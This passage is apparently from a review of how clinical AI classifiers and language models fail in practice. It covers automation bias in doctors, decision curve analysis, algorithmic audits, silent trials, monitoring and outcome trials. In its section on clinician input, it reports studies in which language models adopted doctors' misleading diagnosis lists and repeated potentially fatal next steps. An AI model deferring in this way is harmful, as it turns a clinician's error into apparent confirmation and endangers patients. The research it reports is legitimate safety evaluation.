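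In the first experiment, doctors left an average of 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about seven of those 13 would have recovered only if given the drug. In the second, doctors thought a useless drug worked, and that it worked better in one group. Following the classification also limited what they could learn, because finding out that a drug does nothing requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones. The doctors left just six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

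The doctors had no medical history or knowledge of the disease to draw on, so relying on the AI may have been sensible at first. Vinas and colleagues accept this and advise caution in applying the results to real care, but argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the doctors' opinion of the drug.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes another experiment, in which radiologists did have their own evidence to judge by. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories and showed them suggested categories that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

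| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At that error rate, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of mammograms right and the very experienced about 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would get 70%. Review by the very experienced radiologists therefore added almost nothing to overall accuracy, even though they corrected nearly half of the errors.

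Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a randomised trial to measure it in doctors using ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. In the trial, 44 doctors trained in using AI each received six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model's advice. The advice was free of errors for half of the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the rest.

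The doctors scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals which suggests that flawed advice is worse. Wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below its unaided level, and correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely.

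Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Toma and Yusupov give the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. So telling doctors to be more sceptical could prevent some errors and cause others. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or use it in a structured way.

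Clinicians stop some errors in real care. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a language model used in African primary care, in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final medical record and the other 48 (42%) did not.

### When the clinician makes the first mistake

A doctor who receives an uncertain case may ask a language model for a second opinion, and will often mention a suspected diagnosis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the model's answer, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. These included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model first answered without a doctor's input. It then saw the same case with a doctor's list of possible diagnoses and next steps,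 and an instruction to do its own analysis.

When the list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to include that diagnosis in their own lists. Some of this increase probably came from copying the expert's list. The researchers also wrote misleading lists that left out the right diagnosis, as an inexperienced doctor's might. On average, these made the models 5.4 points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro.

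The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, which doctors had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to death, and the most resistant version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. A doctor who sees a model repeat a mistake may take the repetition for independent confirmation.

Lopez and colleagues cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% by running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. On the three models they tried, telling the model that the doctor was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert lists. A doctor could also ask for the model's opinion before giving their own.

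### Telling a model that it is wrong

If a clinician notices an error, the software may still make further recommendations about the same patient. Chen and colleagues tested what happens next by replaying 300 patient cases in stages, asking language models to recommend tests and treatments using only the information available at each point. When a model made its first serious error, the researchers continued the case in several ways. In one, they told the model only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Reviewers with clinical backgrounds judged the outcomes of 150 such errors.

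| | Rejection only | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and next decision acceptable and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated safety problem within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

An explained correction was far more effective, and it worked equally well in ordinary prose and in a structured format. If the model had to fix its own errors, an interface that only lets doctors accept or reject a recommendation would therefore leave most of those errors unresolved.

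New problems may have increased because the models kept relying on a correction after new test results made it outdated. Counting the new problems, only 39.6% of the explained corrections led to a fully safe recovery. At least 100 of the 150 errors came from fairly small open-weight models, so the best current systems might recover more often. A doctor who spots an error can also treat the patient correctly without waiting for the software to agree.

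The study supplied the corrections, so it doesn't measure how often doctors would have noticed the errors. Some of its other results suggest that noticing them would be difficult. The most common failure in the hospital cases was leaving out an urgent action, which a reviewer can notice only by thinking of the missing action independently. Checking only the final diagnosis would not be enough, because in 55.2% of the hospital cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, the model had made at least one recommendation that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

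Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. When ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether each could cause moderate or severe harm was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answer for a case passed to a clinician may therefore depend on who is on duty.

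## Which tests reveal a harmful classifier before and after it is used?

No single test can find every fault that makes a classifier harmful. Checking the threshold relies on the labels without testing them, and measuring accuracy does not show what doctors do with the result. The table lists each fault with the test most likely to find it.

| Fault | Test | When |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold does not suit the harm each error does | Decision curve analysis | Before use, on past data |
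| The label records the wrong thing, or a class is missing | Review with clinicians | Before use |
| Errors are concentrated in a subgroup or subtype | Error analysis and audit | Before use, then at intervals |
| The classifier behaves differently in this hospital | Silent trial | Just before use |
| Performance changes over time | Monitoring | During use |
| Acting on the output harms patients | Randomised trial | During a controlled introduction |

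### Weighing the two kinds of error

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 as a way to work out whether acting on a model's flags does more good than harm. The analyst first chooses p, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would want to act. If n is the number of patients, TP the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives, then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

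The last fraction converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. Someone who would act only when the risk is at least 5% thinks a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false positive, so each false positive cancels 1/19 of a true positive.

Of 10,000 patients, the classifier in the first worked example flagged 240 with the condition and 1,940 without it. The table keeps those flags fixed and changes only p. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

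| Risk at which one would act (p) | Net benefit of the classifier | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.014 | −0.021 |
| 10% | 0.002 | −0.078 |
| 15% | −0.010 | −0.141 |

At a 5% threshold, using the classifier is as good as finding 138 cases with no false alarms. At 15%, the hospital would do better not to use it. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* notes that the highest possible net benefit is the share of patients with the condition. That share is 0.03 here, so the classifier's net benefit of 0.014 at the 5% threshold is almost half the maximum.

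These flags are worth acting on only if p, the lowest risk at which someone would treat a patient, is between 0.8% and 11%. The upper limit is the PPV, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and the lower limit is the same share among unflagged patients (60 of 7,820). Treating everybody is better than following the flags if p is below this range, and treating nobody is better if p is above it.

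A full decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of reasonable values of p, each time flagging the patients whose predicted risk is at least p. Many readers find the graph confusing. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling its axes "benefit" and "preference", and recommending a model if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences.

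A decision curve is useful when other measures disagree. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the method's statistics, describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One ranked men better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but was partly miscalibrated. A urologist couldn't choose between the models from those two findings alone. Net benefit accounts for both, because it is calculated from the number of patients who would be sent for biopsy under each model and how many of them turn out to have cancer.

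However, the count of true positives depends on how the disease is defined. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV of the sepsis model's flags was 11.4% by Sepsis-3 but at most 5.6% by SEP-1. For a doctor who would act at a risk of 8%, the same flags would have a positive net benefit under Sepsis-3 and a negative one under SEP-1, and the calculation cannot show which definition is right.

### Reviewing the labels and the list of classes

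Reviewers can check a label before anyone trains a model. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) first write down the clinical goal and what the tool is meant to predict. They use these to specify an ideal label, including who should assign it and from what evidence, and then compare it with the label the developers used. The algorithm that chose patients for extra help used the next year's cost as its label, when the ideal label would have measured need, and reviewers could have seen this mismatch without any data.

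Kernahan and colleagues applied this method to ten papers from 2023 and 2024 about tools that read the text of health records. Where they found a mismatch, the developers had chosen the label based on the data they could get. The papers justified continuing by citing other goals, and their imprecise wording could hide that the tool no longer served the original one. Kernahan's team had no access to the data and sometimes had to infer the ideal label, so a label that passed could still be wrong.

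Clinicians can also look at what a model has learned. *Do no harm* (Wiens, Saria, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicted infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Clinicians reviewing the medicines that the model associated with high risk noticed oral vancomycin, which doctors use to treat the infection. The model was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected the disease. The developers fixed this by training the model only on data from at least two days before the diagnosis.

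Testing the class list requires unselected patients. Developers can include everyone who arrives at the clinic over a few weeks and ask a specialist to record all their conditions, including those the classifier has no class for. The pilot study at the São Paulo shelter used roughly this method, and anyone planning to use a retinopathy classifier there as a general eye check could have seen the risk from its results.

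These reviews require few resources, but they depend on someone knowing what to question. Doctors used the standard grade for knee arthritis for decades, although it leaves out some causes of knee pain. Developers may also lack a routine for asking such questions. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 40 people at 15 American organisations in 2019 and 2020. The developers knew that their tools could direct care away from patients who needed it, but they had no robust procedure for assessing such harms and differed widely on how responsible they were for preventing them.

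### Looking for concentrated errors

In a medical algorithmic audit, a team looks for the worst mistakes a classifier could make, rather than estimating its average performance. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method from technology companies' internal audits. The auditors define what the classifier is for, map the steps of care around it, collect its data and earlier test results, test it, and decide what to change.

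During the mapping, they carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. They list the ways each step could fail and score each failure for how often it would happen, how severe it would be and how easily it would go undetected. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes these examples of why a model might give a faulty prediction:

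| Cause | Frequency | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The unreliable model's risk number is 48 times as high as the broken hardware's, mostly because nobody would notice that the model was unreliable. The scores are subjective, and Liu and colleagues warn against using the number to measure safety or to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. The number is for deciding what to test first.

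The auditors then compare error rates between groups of patients. Some groups are easy to compare because the records already contain age, sex or hospital. One retinal system falsely flagged about 27% of people without the target disease in two groups from Singapore, compared with about 8% in one clinic's patients (specificities of 73.3% and 92.2%). For other groups, such as patients whose X-rays show a chest drain, a specialist has to label the images first. Nobody can label every possible subtype, so auditors use the risk priority numbers to choose which ones to label.

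Auditors should also read through the individual errors to look for patterns that nobody predicted. Finally, they can alter the input to see what misleads the model. Researchers who did this to a Covid-19 classifier found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the "left" or "right" markers on chest X-rays could mislead it.

### An audit of a hip fracture classifier

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues audited a neural network that detects hip fractures in emergency department X-rays in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other images from the same hospital, half of them with fractures, it did better than any of the doctors they tested.

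| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC on 400 X-rays | 0.994 (five radiologists: 0.969) |
| Planned subgroups, by age, sex and type of fracture | No obviously abnormal behaviour |
| Reading through every error | 50% error rate in six hips with abnormal bones, against 2.5% overall |
| 81 X-rays from Stanford, AUROC | 0.980 |
| The same 81 X-rays, sensitivity at the original threshold | 75.0%, down from 95.5% |

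Analysis of the planned subgroups did not reveal the problem with abnormal bones. A radiologist noticed it while reviewing the network's mistakes, then labelled every hip deformed by Paget's disease (a disorder of bone growth) or by a misshapen joint. There were six such hips, and they accounted for three of the ten errors in the whole test.

The radiologist also found that the network had missed a fracture so displaced that a doctor would hardly miss it. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network suggested that it relied mainly on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck. In this patient, the broken pieces happened to form a smooth curve there, which might explain the error. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that one error is too little to support this explanation, and that such maps are not fully reliable.

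The Stanford result would have mattered most to patients, because the network missed 10 of 40 fractures at its original threshold. It ranked the American X-rays almost as well as the Australian ones but gave them lower scores. To get sensitivity back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. A hospital that had looked only at the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have concluded that the network was ready to use.

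Six hips and 81 X-rays are limited evidence. With three errors in six cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The researchers say an audit is meant to discover possible failures, not to establish how common they are, which is reasonable as long as someone follows up. Estimating the error rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 hips with abnormal bones, or around 6,400 X-rays if such hips were equally common. The evidence for the fall in sensitivity at Stanford is stronger, because a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance even with 40 fractures.

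Someone still has to decide what to do about an audit's findings. For this classifier, Liu and colleagues suggest further monitoring, and excluding patients with deformed hips if the problem is confirmed. But staff can exclude these patients only if they recognise them before the network reads the X-ray. The excluded patients would also miss any benefit the classifier brings, which is unfair if the groups it handles badly already get worse care.

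### Running the classifier in silence

In a silent trial, the classifier scores real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them don't see the scores. The trial shows whether the classifier suits the hospital's own data, equipment and patients, without letting wrong outputs affect care. It also gives cleaner labels than a test during use, because alerts that staff don't see can't influence which patients are labelled as having sepsis.

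*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets. If the hospital had relied on the development results and used the first version, its doctors would have received predictions no better than chance.

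A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the classifier, so it will not reveal alert fatigue or automation bias. If the trial finds a sensitivity of 80% but staff later act on only half of the correct alerts, the classifier will help with at most 40% of cases. Wiens and colleagues recommend showing the silent scores to a separate group of clinical experts, who can review errors as they happen. This review would catch more strange outputs, but experts with time to examine them may not respond to alerts as a nurse would at the end of a night shift.

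Silent evaluation delays the use of a model that might help patients. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that predict deterioration in hospital, found that silent evaluations took from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. If COMPOSER prevented 22 deaths in five months at San Diego, about 19 patients it could have saved would have died during a silent trial of average length there. *Transforming sepsis management* raises a related concern about consent when a system can produce useful warnings that nobody passes on. The objection is strongest for a model that other hospitals have shown to help. For an untested model, nobody yet knows whether the hidden warnings are useful, and the infants' kidney model shows that they may not be.

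Hospitals also have little guidance on how long a silent trial should last or what it should measure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found that methods and measures varied greatly. A hospital therefore needs to ask what the trial tested when a manufacturer says its product has passed one.

### Monitoring after the classifier is in use

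Patients, equipment and treatments change, so a classifier that passed every earlier test can still become harmful. The share of patients it flags is the easiest thing to monitor because it requires no labels. If 14% of patients at each site had a fracture, the hip fracture network would flag about 14% of patients in Adelaide but only 10.5% at Stanford. A fall of that size over time should prompt someone to investigate, although it could also mean that fewer patients had fractures.

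Measuring accuracy is harder, because hospitals don't routinely learn every patient's correct class. In the worked example, the classifier flags 240 patients with the condition and misses 60. If doctors investigate only the flagged patients, nobody diagnoses the other 60, and the hospital's records will show a sensitivity of 100%. Staff could investigate a random sample of the unflagged patients, but a sample of 500 would include only about four with the condition. Liu and colleagues suggest also using adverse event reports and staff feedback, while being open about how incomplete these are.

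Whether a test detects a problem also depends on the measure it uses. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration got worse earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC, which measures ranking, could have missed the decline in calibration. Averages can also hide changes over time. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a Covid-19 model whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 within that period.

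Steady results on every measure of accuracy are weak evidence that a classifier is safe once doctors act on its predictions. In the radiotherapy example, the AUROC rose as more patients died, but the hospital could have found the harm by counting survivors among all the patients the model had scored. A hospital should therefore record what treatment each class of patients received and what happened to them, and compare this with the period before it began using the classifier.

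Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance, called a hard stop, below which the hospital immediately switches the classifier off. This avoids arguments during a crisis. But a hard stop on accuracy would not have triggered in the radiotherapy example, and one on survival might trigger because a bad winter raised deaths. Only a comparison with similar patients treated at the same time can show whether the classifier or the winter lowered survival.

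### What randomised trials add

A randomised trial assigns the classifier to patients, doctors or wards by chance. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would explain is due to the classifier and how staff used it. Of the tests in this section, only a randomised trial directly measures whether using a classifier helps or harms, and it still works when the predictions change the outcomes.

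*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a study of sepsis alerts in which patients had 18.7% lower mortality if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than if the clinician responded later or not at all. Staff probably respond faster to patients who are obviously infected and on shifts with enough nurses, and both could affect survival regardless of the alert. The review rated the study at serious risk of bias for that reason, and says that the evidence that sepsis alerts reduce deaths comes from non-randomised studies.

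*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports results from a single-centre trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients, rather than individuals, to a machine-learning sepsis alert or usual care.

| Sepsis patients given antibiotics | Alert compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Within one hour of arrival | 68% against about 60% |
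| Within three hours | About 5.5 percentage points higher |

For every 12 patients with sepsis, the alert led to about one more receiving antibiotics within the hour. Because the study was randomised, this is good evidence that the alert changed what doctors did, but weaker evidence that patients benefited. Faster treatment should help people who have sepsis, but the figures don't show how many people without sepsis also received antibiotics, or whether fewer patients died.

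Trials that measure deaths need far more patients. A trial would need about 4,100 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, the effect estimated for COMPOSER. Enrolling them would take about three years at the rate the two San Diego emergency departments saw such patients. If the true fall was from 10.3% to 9.5%, enrolling enough patients would take nearly 16 years, and by then the model, the staff and the treatments would all have changed.

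Randomising individual patients can also be impractical. Wiens and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert changes how doctors work, so they would have to switch between two routines from one patient to the next, which could be unsafe. They suggest introducing the system one unit at a time, in a stepped-wedge trial. Every unit eventually gets the classifier, and the units still waiting serve as the comparison. Assigning whole units usually requires more patients than assigning individuals, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

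Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. If a serious harm affects 1 in 1,000 patients without the classifier and 2 in 1,000 with it, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller tests can be falsely reassuring, since a hospital that sees no dangerous errors in 300 patients can rule out only error rates above about 1%. Audits are more promising for rare harms because auditors can seek out the patients most at risk. Liu and colleagues also want hospitals to report errors that staff caught in time, since another hospital may lack the safeguard that stopped them.

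### How often do hospitals and manufacturers run these tests?

Surveys of American hospitals suggest that testing is becoming more common, though it is far from universal. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives these figures for hospitals that use machine learning:

| Evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
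| Bias, for all or most models | 45% | 56.9% |
| Performance after introduction | – | 58.1% |

The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full audit to a single calculation. A hospital that had compared the cost-predicting algorithm's scores with actual costs could truthfully have said it had evaluated accuracy. Monitoring can also start late. *State of the AI* describes a radiology programme that was set up in 2019 to put its own algorithms into practice and began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024.

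Few AI medical devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found that 34 of the devices (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial and 12 had posted results (2 Minute Medicine, *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*). Only three had been tested for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital, and the researchers described even those studies as modest in size (The Medical Republic, *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*). In radiology, which accounts for more than three quarters of the devices, 0.3% had a registered trial (AuntMinnie, *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*).

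These counts may be slightly low, because the researchers searched only one trial registry and one publication database. They also leave out many tools in this field. Nichol and colleagues note that only a relatively small subset of predictive tools in health care qualifies as medical devices under FDA rules.

A useful way to judge whether untested devices are more dangerous is to compare their recall rate with that of tested devices. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that recalls were uncommon, tended to come soon after clearance, and mostly involved products without clinical validation. But so few devices have been through a trial that most recalled devices would be untested even if trials made no difference.

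Requiring an outcome trial before every clearance would be slow and expensive, and many devices would never reach patients they could help. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose staged requirements instead, epocrates reports. Manufacturers would test a device on representative past data before clearance, study it in real clinical work around the time of clearance, and run outcome trials at several centres afterwards. Meanwhile, hospitals would vet each tool against local standards and track its performance. Patients would depend on that local monitoring until the outcome trials finished, but about four in ten hospitals using machine learning did not report doing it in 2024.
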